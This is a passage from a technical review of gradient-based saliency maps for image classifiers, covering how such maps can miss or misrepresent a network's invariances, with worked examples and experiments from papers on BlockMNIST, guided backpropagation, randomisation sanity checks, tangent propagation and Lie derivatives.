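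A network with two blocks of two pixels shows how a map can fail to show the invariance. In each block, the digit one is (1, 0), the digit zero is (0, 1) and the null pattern is (1, 1). The network subtracts the second pixel of each block from the first and adds the two results. With a one in the top block and the null pattern in the lower block, the input is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the score is 1 + 0 = 1. Erasing the pattern changes the input to (1, 0, 0, 0) and leaves the score at 1. But the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), so the map is equally bright in both blocks. The lower weights cannot be zero, because the network needs them to detect a digit in that block. As in the heartbeat example, the invariance involves pixels changing together, while the map shows the effect of changing each pixel alone.

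Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified version of the data, in which the signal appears in one of the first d/2 blocks and never in the other d/2. They considered networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width that separate the two classes by the largest possible margin, which training approaches if it converges. For small enough noise, at least one such network has a gradient that is the same size in every block that could contain the signal and zero in the rest. They then trained a network with ten inputs, five of which could carry the signal, and 10,000 hidden units, and found that its gradient weighted those five inputs equally.

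The bright null block correctly describes the network. Its pixels have non-zero derivatives because adding small strokes resembling a digit would change the score. But the brightness does not mean that the existing pattern supports the prediction. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that gradients reflect such hypothetical changes, but warn that people can easily misread saliency maps when using them to explain a decision.

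A dark null block is ambiguous too:

| Position of digit in training | Training | Null block in the map | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top or bottom | Standard | Bright | 99.99% with the digit in either block |
| Top or bottom | Adversarial | Dark | 99.99% with the digit in either block |
| Always top | Standard | Dark | About 55% with the digit at the bottom |

The networks in the last row make little use of the lower block, since they do little better than the 50% expected from guessing when the digit moves there. The adversarially trained networks in the middle row classify a digit in either block almost perfectly, so their dark null block shows only that small changes there have little effect. This may be because adversarial training gives hidden units negative biases, which keep them switched off until enough of a digit is present. Shah and colleagues observed mostly negative biases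 in a simplified network, but their account of its final state is a conjecture.

They also ran a test on real images. In each image, they kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks on these images. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the networks trained on the large-gradient pixels should be more accurate. When the gradients came from ResNets trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, or on a ten-class version of ImageNet, those networks were less accurate whenever less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. For three other convolutional networks, with 20% of the pixels kept, the large-gradient pixels changed accuracy by about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points relative to the small-gradient pixels after standard training, and by about 15 after adversarial training. The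 test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original ones, which is plausible but hard to check.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) interpret the leakage differently. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, they repeated the experiment with integrated gradients and took leakage to mean that the network relies on the null block. Their standard network was 99.17% accurate and had a leakage score of 3.597. After they edited its weights using a single cleaned image, the score fell to 2.417 and accuracy was 99.03%.

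Integrated gradients do not show whether the network relies on the block. In the four-pixel example, with an all-zero baseline, they assign the null pattern the values 1 and −1, although the pattern as a whole contributes nothing. Erasing the block is a more direct test, and in the 2021 experiment it rarely changed the prediction. Scores could still have shifted without changing the predicted class, so the network may still rely on the block to some extent.

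Findings on adversarially trained networks also conflict. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) reports that integrated gradients reveal leakage in these networks too, whereas Shah and colleagues found none with the same method. The strength of the adversarial training may explain the difference, since a larger budget made the gradients more informative in the tests on real images.

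### Adding a constant to every image

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) also describes an experiment with a known right answer, but it tested the explanation method rather than the network. The researchers trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The second network has the same weights as the first, but each first-layer bias changes from b to b − w · m, where w is the unit's weights and m is the constant shift. The two changes cancel, so both networks give identical outputs for corresponding images and are 98.3% accurate.

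For example, take a first-layer unit with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.5. At the input (1, 0) it computes 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. After the shift, the input is (0, −1), the new bias is 1.5, and the unit computes 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The gradient is (2, −1) in both cases. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant of the saliency map, gives (2, 0) before the shift and (0, 1) after it, so the pixel ranked most important changes from the first to the second even though the unit's output is the same.

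Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which modifies the backward pass, passed the test. So did PatternAttribution, which estimates the signal from the covariance between inputs and outputs. Gradient times input failed, as did layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, because the value of black also moved from 0 to −1, but failed with a baseline fixed at zero.

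Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a drawing of a cat, faint enough to leave the digit visible. Gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline all produced maps with a cat in them. Integrated gradients fails here because of its baseline, not because it averages gradients. Adding the same pattern to the baseline as to every image leaves the maps unchanged, whatever the pattern, because the gradients along the path and the difference between image and baseline stay the same.

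The paper calls this property of the method *input invariance*. The test compares two networks on matching inputs, not one network on an image and an altered copy. The first network might misclassify the shifted digits. The test is also easy to pass, since a map that showed only the first-layer weights and ignored the image would pass. The result is still useful to anyone who compares maps to find invariances, because a method that fails can produce differences that come only from how the pixels are encoded.

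### Newer networks and vision transformers

The experiments above used convolutional or fully connected networks, the earliest of which are now outdated. Many current image models are *vision transformers*, which cut the image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them. Recent tests of gradient maps on these models mostly use ordinary images in which someone has outlined the object or region of interest. These tests are less strict than BlockMNIST because a network may use the background, and a map that highlights the background would then be correct.

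*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of each saliency map's total brightness that fell inside the object's outline in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The object covered 18% of the picture on average, so a random map would place 18% of its brightness there. Plain gradient maps placed 44% inside the outline for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 30% for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer.

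The difference is not simply between convolutional networks and transformers. MobileViT, which combines convolution with attention, scored 0.46, and two transformers with a form of attention that needs less computation scored 0.43 and 0.38. The models also ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so Nishankar and colleagues could not separate the effects of architecture and size. They also scored the maps by whether the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. On that measure ViT-B/16 scored 0.65, but the boxes were so large that a random pixel scored about 0.6. Simonyan and colleagues had to predict the box itself, which is a harder task.

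Increasing a model's size alone does not seem to make its maps match the outlines better. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 models, including transformers with 86 million and 303 million parameters, on pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays. They used five explanation methods, including the plain gradient. In most comparisons, the larger models did no better. Some models classified well even though their maps had almost no precision in locating the outlined region. These models may have relied on something outside the region, or the maps may have failed to show what they relied on, and comparing the maps with the outlines cannot show which.

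*LibraGrad* (2024) attributes the poor maps of vision transformers to an imbalance in how gradients flow backwards through the network. Correcting this imbalance improved every gradient-based method in tests on eight architectures. However, the corrected backward pass no longer computes the exact derivative, so the network may still be sensitive even to very small changes in a pixel whose value in the new map is zero.

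Other recent methods measure the effect of large changes directly, without gradients. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide an image into regions and search for a small set that keeps the probability of the class high when a baseline image replaces everything else. They test a vision transformer, among other networks, and include the plain gradient among the methods they compare against. Search methods of this kind now lead the standard tests, which add or remove regions and measure the change in output. If the probability stays the same after a replacement, the network is invariant to that particular change, just as the BlockMNIST networks' decisions were invariant to erasing the null block. The network may still react to other changes in the same regions, such as the appearance of a second object.

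## Gradient maps of hidden units

A backward pass can start at any unit, so the method that maps a class score can also map a hidden unit. The plain gradient usually looks noisy for units deep in a network, but two modified backward passes give much sharper pictures. Zeiler and Fergus used one of them to argue that units become more invariant from layer to layer. Later experiments showed that these pictures depend surprisingly little on which unit is mapped.

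### Three backward rules

The modified methods are the *deconvolutional network* of Zeiler and Fergus and *guided backpropagation*, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). The deconvolutional network needs no training because it runs the original network in reverse with the same filters. Zeiler and Fergus pass an image through the network, set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and send that one back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvolutional network treats convolutions and max pooling exactly as the gradient does. Both modified methods differ from the gradient only at the ReLUs.

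On the way back, each ReLU receives a value R from the layer above and passes a value T to the layer below. Let y be the number that entered the ReLU in the forward pass, and let 1[...] equal 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three rules are:

- Gradient: T = R · 1[y > 0]
- Deconvolutional network: T = R · 1[R > 0]
- Guided backpropagation: T = R · 1[y > 0] · 1[R > 0]

Four ReLUs with mixed signs cover all the cases:

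| | ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input y | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Value from above R | 4 | 5 | −6 | −7 |
| Gradient | 4 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU 2 was switched off, so small changes to its input have no effect on the unit, but the deconvolutional network still passes on the 5. ReLU 3 was active, and raising its output would lower the unit's response, but only the gradient keeps the −6 that shows this. Zeiler and Fergus discarded negative values because feature maps contain none after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction shouldn't either. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to leave out neurons that reduce the response of the unit they were visualising. They acknowledged that the result is no longer a true gradient.

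The unit ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2), a variant of the heartbeat example, has gradient (1, −1) at the input (7, 5). This correctly implies that raising both inputs equally leaves the response unchanged. Both modified rules discard the −1 and give (1, 0), which would wrongly imply that the response rises. They therefore hide any invariance that comes from one input cancelling another, and their maps cannot replace the gradient g in the formula f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g · δ.

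### Pooling switches

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood but not its position, so it cannot be reversed from the pooled values alone. Zeiler and Fergus therefore record the position of each maximum during the forward pass, in what they call *switches*. On the backward pass, they return each value to its recorded position, which is also how backpropagation routes the gradient through max pooling.

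The three-pixel edge detector responds equally to (3, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 1), but its gradient moves with the edge. This difference must come from the switch, which records where the edge was. Sending the value to a fixed position in the pooling region would produce the same map for both images. The switches therefore restore to the map the positional information that pooling removed from the response.

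Springenberg and colleagues trained a 12-layer convolutional network on ImageNet without max pooling, so the deconvolutional network had no switches to use. It gave clear patterns for units in the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher ones. They attributed this to the greater invariance of higher units. A unit with little invariance responds to roughly one pattern, which a backward pass can reconstruct, but a more invariant unit has no single best image, so its visualisation must take details from a particular photograph. Guided backpropagation can get these details without switches, from the record of which ReLUs were active. When the researchers replaced the network's strides with max pooling after training, guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches.

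### The nine strongest activations

To support their claim about invariance, Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected feature maps in layers 2 to 5 of their eight-layer network and found the nine strongest activations of each across the ImageNet validation photographs. They projected each activation back to pixels separately and showed the nine projections next to the original image patches. All nine patterns excite the same feature map, so the differences between them should show which variations the map is invariant to. Zeiler and Fergus preferred this method to second-derivative analysis, which they considered too simple for higher layers.

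Layer 2 responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had more complex invariances and grouped similar textures, such as mesh patterns and text. The patterns in layer 4 varied considerably but were more class-specific, such as dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in a wide range of poses. The nine patches for one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background rather than the foreground objects.

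Each projection shows one dog in one pose, so the variety is visible only when images are compared. The evidence that the feature map tolerates other poses is that they also appear among its nine strongest activations. A reader could see this in the photographs without any backward pass. The projections help by narrowing down which part of each patch matters, as they did with the grass.

The comparison is also limited to what the dataset contains. If all its keyboards had dark keys, all nine keyboards would be dark whether or not the feature map was invariant to colour. Photographs differ in many ways at once. If two dogs differ in pose and lighting, and one difference raises the response while the other lowers it, both dogs can rank highly even though the map is invariant to neither change. The pictures also don't show how far the response falls between first and ninth place.

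Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections by sliding a grey square over three photographs and recording the total activity of the strongest layer-5 feature map in each. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the region visible in the projection. This is good evidence that the projections show the right part of the image, but it does not test their finer details. In one photograph, the strongest feature map responded to text on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A saliency map of a strongly active unit can therefore highlight a different region from the one the class score depends on most.

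### Changing the unit but not the image

Images chosen because they excite a unit already partly show what it responds to, so a backward projection that only redrew their important edges would look like a convincing description of the unit. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much the projection itself adds. They passed an image through AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and kept its pooling switches and ReLU states fixed while changing only where the backward pass started. The starting points were the most active neuron in a layer, another neuron chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons.

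The pictures for different neurons barely differed, especially in the deepest layers, with any of the three methods tested: the deconvolutional network, the plain gradient, and a combined method with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the pictures depend mainly on information recorded in the forward pass and are poor direct descriptions of individual neurons.

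They also measured how much that record reveals about the image by training networks to reconstruct the image from AlexNet's output plus part of the record. Compared with using the ReLU states alone, the error was 36% lower with the switches and 46% lower with both. The sharp edges in the pictures came mainly from discarding negative values, rather than from the record. In a comparison of eight versions of the backward pass, edges became clear only when the method discarded these values, while switches improved the pictures slightly.

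The maps still contained useful information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi computed them from the most active class score for each of 4,276 photographs, used them to separate objects from their backgrounds, and measured the overlap with outlines drawn by people. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1%, the combined method 55.6% and the deconvolutional network 48.3%. A fixed blob that ignored the image scored 46.3%. AlexNet had been trained to recognize fewer than half of the object categories, so the gradient and the combined method seem to find whatever stands out in the foreground, not the object that a particular neuron prefers.

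### Why the pictures resemble the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained mathematically how a picture can be sharp without depending on the unit. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores, all with random weights. If there are enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class score it starts from. The gradient and the deconvolutional network return random noise.

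A two-pixel example shows why. Let the patch be (1, 0) and the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The network has two copies of each filter, one with a weight of +1 to the class score and one with −1. Only the first two filters respond positively to the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps filters that are both active and positively weighted, so it adds (1, 1) and (1, −1) to get (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The gradient includes both copies of each active filter, and their contributions cancel. The deconvolutional network adds the positively weighted copies of all four filters, which also cancel. With random weights, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise. Changing the negative class weights from −1 to −3 would lower the score from 0 to −4, but guided backpropagation would still return (2, 0).

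Max pooling makes the deconvolutional network behave much like guided backpropagation. The largest value in a pooling region usually comes from an active ReLU, so the switches send the backward values mainly to active filters. Nie and colleagues confirmed this in a network with random weights, where the deconvolutional network produced noise until they added a pooling layer. Without pooling, the method therefore fails even when the network has learned no invariances, so its failure is not evidence that higher units are invariant. This weakens Springenberg and colleagues' explanation of why the method failed in higher layers.

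Small filters also help guided backpropagation recover the image. A 3 by 3 pixel patch in three colours has only 27 values, so around a thousand random filters are enough to recover it with an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, where each hidden unit receives the whole image, guided backpropagation produced only noise with 4,096 hidden units.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the input image. The first layer of VGG-16 has filters that respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the guided image, and later convolutional layers remove more. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights one layer at a time, leaving random weights in the layers above. The guided image changed as they loaded the convolutional layers but hardly changed when they loaded the final, fully connected ones. The image therefore depends on training, but mainly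 through filtering that many units share.

They also compared the maps of two randomly chosen class scores for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for either modified method, in both a trained and a random VGG-16. When a tiny change to a panda image made the trained network classify it as a busby (a tall fur hat), the gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

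The gradient's high sensitivity to class seems to conflict with the result of Mahendran and Vedaldi, probably because they compared pictures by eye, while Nie and colleagues also measured distances pixel by pixel. Two noisy maps can be bright over the same dog and still differ at almost every pixel. If this explanation is right, the fine detail of a gradient map depends on the unit, but where the map is bright depends mostly on the image.

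### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, while keeping the image and the class score the same. They did this in 17 stages, starting with the class scores and ending at the first layer, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. In a separate test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

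The four measures of similarity were the rank correlation between pixels with signs, the same correlation without signs, and two measures of visual structure. Gradient maps of 50 photographs had an average similarity to random noise of less than 0.002 on all four, so a high value would be meaningful.

Gradient maps changed when the network's weights changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map by weighting the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and neither did maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided maps from trained and random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

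For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the photographed bird was still visible in the new maps. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the gradient is. Someone looking only at absolute values could easily mistake such a map for one from a trained network.

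Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They compared methods like guided backpropagation to edge detectors, which need neither a model nor training data. Even the plain gradient can resemble an edge detector in a very simple convolutional network with random weights. This is because the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active, and that pattern changes at an edge.

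These tests were first used on class scores and need a slight change for hidden units. Randomising the layers above a hidden unit cannot change its response, so its map should stay the same. A more informative test changes the unit's own weights, the layers below it, or which unit is mapped, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a gradient map can depend on every weight that affects the unit and still be identical for two units with different invariances, as it was for x1² + x2² and 6x1 + 8x2.

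### Replies to the randomisation test

Later work found the problem in many more methods. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods with modified backward rules on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images for each. All except DeepLIFT gave maps nearly independent of the later layers. The methods that failed included the deconvolutional network and PatternAttribution, which had passed Kindermans and colleagues' test of adding a constant to every image.

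For several of these methods, the cause is that they pass back only positive contributions, so the backward pass multiplies a chain of matrices without negative entries. Suppose each layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). Starting from (1, 0) gives (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13), while (0, 1) gives (1, 2), (4, 5) and (13, 14). The two starting vectors are at right angles, but after three layers the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors is 0.997. The map therefore ends up almost the same, apart from its scale, whichever unit the pass starts from. A layer with one negative entry, which turns (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), would keep the vectors at right angles. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other.

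| Method | Result of randomising later layers | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | Map changes | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline remains | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Both groups |
| Deconvolutional network, PatternAttribution | Map hardly changes, apart from occasional sign flips | Sixt and colleagues |
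| DeepLIFT | Map changes | Sixt and colleagues |

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and every tested method that leaves the gradient unmodified respond to randomisation, but noted that the randomisation technique matters. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) showed that gradient times input still produced an outline of the digit 3 for a network fitted to randomised data, and that the paper's modified version removed most of this outline.

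Other replies questioned the test itself. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) reviews several of them, some about how researchers process the maps before comparing them and others about the task the network performs. Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising layers from the top tends to preserve the scale of the activations below, so large activations keep contributing strongly. They also found that methods rank differently in randomisation tests than in tests that cover up pixels.

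Zheng and colleagues extend the image-recovery result to relevance propagation and related methods, under weaker assumptions about the random weights. They propose that such maps show the input information a network uses, not a score for each pixel. This is a reasonable way to use the maps, but it means no longer claiming that they describe a particular unit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks.

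### Gradients and reconstructions

Zeiler and Fergus described their backward pass as reconstructing the activity in the layer below. *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) explains why a backpropagated signal is not a reconstruction. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and halves its second, so the state (3, 4) becomes (6, 2). Backpropagating (6, 2) doubles the first value and halves the second again, which gives (12, 1). A reconstruction would undo the layer and return (3, 4). The backpropagated signal makes the first input look far more important than the second, although the second was larger.

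Shu's method corrects the backpropagated signal at selected layers. A linear map, fitted to many examples, converts the signal into an estimate of the earlier activations. The method then runs that estimate forward, measures the mismatch and uses a second linear map to reduce it. Repeating these steps down to the input produces an image in one backward pass. The method worked on convolutional networks and vision transformers, and a version for the language model GPT-2 small reconstructs word embeddings instead of pixels.

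Different channels produced different pictures, and an all-zero target produced an all-zero picture, so the method doesn't simply copy the image. However, the result also changed when Shu took the forward pass from another image, as it should, because the method estimates the state behind one particular computation. Many inputs can produce the same internal feature, but Shu deliberately reconstructs only the one associated with the original image. The pictures therefore don't show the other inputs, which make up the feature's invariance.

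Researchers have also recently looked for better units to map. A *sparse autoencoder* learns to describe a layer's activity with a small number of features at a time, each combining many hidden units. Each feature's value is computed from the input, so any of the three backward rules can map it to pixels, with the same limitations. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score, instead of on how active it was. They calculated these contributions with integrated gradients for 50,000 ImageNet photographs and visualised the parts of an image that acted through each group of channels.

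Melander and colleagues found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations at every layer they examined. A hidden unit may therefore respond strongly to a change that does not affect the class score, and a map of that unit alone cannot reveal this. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. Melander and colleagues suggest that these opposing effects may remove correlations between neighbouring parts of the image. Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network discard negative values during the backward pass, so their maps would omit much of this cancellation.

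## Using gradients to measure invariance directly

A heat map shows the effect of changing each pixel alone, but moving or turning an object changes thousands of pixels together. If we specify how a small transformation changes each pixel, we can estimate its effect on the network's output by multiplying each change by that pixel's signed gradient and adding the results. Researchers have used gradients this way since the early 1990s. Transforming the image and running the network again provides a check, though the two methods do not always agree.

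### The derivative along a transformation

Let T(x, a) be the image x after a transformation of size a, such as a rotation by a degrees, with T(x, 0) = x. As a increases from zero, the image follows a curve through pixel space. The curve's initial direction is the tangent direction of the transformation:

t = ∂T(x, a)/∂a at a = 0

Each entry of t is the rate at which one pixel starts to change. By the chain rule, the unit's response starts to change at the rate

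d f(T(x, a))/da = ∇f(x) · t at a = 0

The calculation multiplies the unit's derivative with respect to each pixel by the rate at which the transformation changes that pixel, then adds up the products. If the total is zero, the unit is invariant, to first order, to the transformation.

In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues aimed to teach a network invariances rather than find them. They computed t for handwritten digits of 16 by 16 pixels by rotating a digit by a tiny angle, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle, with some smoothing so that pixel values varied gradually. To the usual training error, they added a penalty for any gap between the actual derivative along t and the desired one, which is zero for an invariance. The tangent directions of small transformations can be added, so a network locally invariant to horizontal and vertical shifts is also locally invariant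 to diagonal ones. In a toy problem with one input, training with the penalty gave stable results after 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 with extra distorted examples instead.

The tangent test detects the invariance that a saliency map of f = x1² + x2² misses. Rotating the pair (x1, x2) initially moves the input along the tangent (−x2, x1, 0), which is (−4, 3, 0) at the input (3, 4, 7). The gradient there is (6, 8, 0), and its inner product with the tangent is −24 + 24 = 0, so f passes. The linear unit h = 6x1 + 8x2 has the same gradient and also passes, although a 90-degree rotation changes its response from 50 to 0. Repeating the test at the rotated input (−4, 3, 7), where the tangent is (−3, −4, 0), distinguishes them, because the inner product is 24 − 24 = 0 for f and −18 − 32 = −50 for h.

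The change over a whole transformation of size A is the sum of the derivatives along the path:

f(T(x, A)) − f(x) = ∫₀ᴬ ∇f(T(x, a)) · ∂T(x, a)/∂a da

A gradient test at one image measures the derivative only at the start of this path. A zero derivative there doesn't guarantee that a 20-pixel shift will leave the response unchanged. For that, the derivative must stay at zero along the whole path, or the increases and decreases in the response must cancel.

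The test can also miss an invariance. The three-pixel edge detector from the first section gives 2 for both (3, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 1), so a shift by one whole pixel does not change its response. Linear interpolation gives (3, 2, 1) halfway between them, where both filter positions return 1, so the response is 1. The tangent direction at (3, 1, 1) is (0, 2, 0), the gradient is (1, −1, 0), and their inner product is −2. The derivative correctly indicates a steep initial fall, but the response returns to 2 by the end of the shift.

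Almost any random change to a large image is nearly at right angles to the gradient. A small inner product between the gradient and the change produced by a shift or rotation is therefore informative only if it is clearly smaller than for random changes of the same length.

### Lie derivatives of trained classifiers

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) turned the tangent test into a measure for comparing large networks. Their *Lie derivative* also covers outputs that should move with the image, such as feature maps. To compute it, they transform the input, undo the transformation on the output, and take the derivative of the result at a = 0. A class score has no position, so there is nothing to undo and its Lie derivative is ∇f · t. The *local equivariance error* is the squared Lie derivative, averaged over images and divided by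 the number of outputs.

If the Lie derivative is zero at every image for all the basic transformations in a family, the network is exactly equivariant to transformations of any size built from them. Nobody can check every image, so Gruver and colleagues call their measure only a proxy for this global property.

"The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance" uses derivatives to measure how much the outputs of 410 ImageNet classifiers change when their inputs are slightly transformed. The classifiers include convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which process image patches with fully connected layers. More accurate networks were more invariant to shifts, rotations and shearing. Among networks of similar accuracy, convolutional ones were not significantly more invariant to shifts than the others, although their designers chose convolution partly for that purpose.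 Larger models, more training data and better training recipes increased invariance more than adding blur before downsampling did. The correlation between invariance and accuracy does not show that invariance improves accuracy, since good training could improve both.

The chain rule also lets us split the error by layer. Each layer's share is its own equivariance error multiplied by the derivatives of all the layers after it. On 100 ImageNet images, much of the error in convolutional networks came from downsampling and from nonlinearities such as ReLU. In vision transformers and Mixers, the largest part came from the first step, which converts the image into patches. For ResNet-50, the breakdown was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts.

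Gruver and colleagues attribute this to *aliasing*. When a layer samples its input too coarsely to represent fine detail, the detail reappears as a false, coarser pattern. As the image shifts, this pattern moves by the wrong distance and sometimes in the wrong direction. ReLU contributes because it cuts off negative values, which creates sharp corners and therefore new fine detail. The edge detector's dip at half a pixel is the same kind of failure, which a test using only whole-pixel shifts cannot detect.

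To see whether their conclusions held beyond tiny transformations, they compared the same networks under shifts of up to 10 pixels and found similar trends. This is evidence for using the derivative to rank models, but not for shifts across half the image. The networks were also less invariant on unfamiliar data, with larger errors on test images than on training images, and larger still on microscope images of tissue and photographs of retinas.

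*Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the local equivariance error to networks that should behave the same at different sampling frequencies. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) uses information theory instead and follows every layer of several kinds of network through training.

### Averaging over many images

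All of these tests require someone to name a transformation. Another approach looks for directions that a unit ignores across a whole dataset. Multiplying a gradient by its own transpose gives a matrix with an entry for every pair of pixels, namely the product of their derivatives. The *average gradient outer product* is the mean of these matrices over many inputs:

M = average of ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

For any direction v of length 1,

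vᵀMv = average of (∇f(x) · v)²

The eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which the response changes fastest, in this average sense. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue near zero is a direction in which small steps hardly affect the response at most inputs. But the average can hide exceptions. An eigenvalue of 0.01 could mean a derivative of 0.1 at every input, or a derivative of 1 at one input in a hundred and 0 at the rest.

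In the heartbeat example, the unit x1 − x2 has the gradient (1, −1) at every input, so M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 for the direction (1, −1) and 0 for (1, 1). The distractor raises both inputs equally, which is a change along (1, 1), so the zero eigenvalue shows that the unit is invariant to it. This information is in the off-diagonal entries of M. The diagonal, here (1, 1), is only an average of squared saliency maps, which don't show the invariance.

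The method works here because the ignored direction is the same for every input. For f = x1² + x2², with x3 ignored, the gradient is (2x1, 2x2, 0). If the pairs (x1, x2) are spread evenly around a circle of radius 5, the averages of x1² and x2² are both 12.5 and the average of x1x2 is 0, so M is a diagonal matrix with entries 50, 50 and 0. The zero correctly shows that x3 is irrelevant, but M doesn't reveal the invariance to rotation, because the tangent direction of the rotation differs at each input. The unit x1² − x2² has exactly the same M, even though a rotation by 90 degrees can change its response from 25 to −25. For the same reason, M cannot be expected to reveal invariance to shifts of an object, whose tangent direction depends on the picture. The local equivariance error avoids this problem by recomputing the tangent direction for each image.

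In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues found that M closely matches what a network's first layer has learned. The layer's weights form a matrix W, and WᵀW measures how strongly the layer responds to each direction in the input. For four fully connected networks trained on attributes of celebrity faces, such as smiling or wearing a necktie, the correlation between WᵀW and M was between 0.970 and 0.998. The match is relevant to invariance because a change in a direction that W maps to zero never reaches the rest of the network, so the network is invariant to steps of any size in that direction, at every input. The researchers proved the match only for particular ways of training fully connected networks, but it also held approximately in experiments with ordinary training.

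They also used the diagonal of M to examine a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, and it highlighted the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lowered the accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the highlighted eye region lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. As the gradients had indicated, swapping the lips was a large change that left most decisions unaltered.

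Zero eigenvalues of M can also come from having too few images. M is built from the outer products of n gradients, so it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. A colour image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, so with 1,000 images, at least 26,648 eigenvalues are zero whatever the network has learned. The corresponding eigenvectors are orthogonal to all 1,000 gradients, but the gradient at another image may well have a component along them.

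### A whole layer at one image

Outer products of gradients can also be summed over the units of a layer instead of over many images. The *Jacobian* J of a layer is a matrix whose rows are the gradients of its units at one image. A small change δ to the image alters the layer's responses by about Jδ, which has squared length δᵀJᵀJδ. The eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are therefore the image changes to which the layer as a whole is most and least sensitive.

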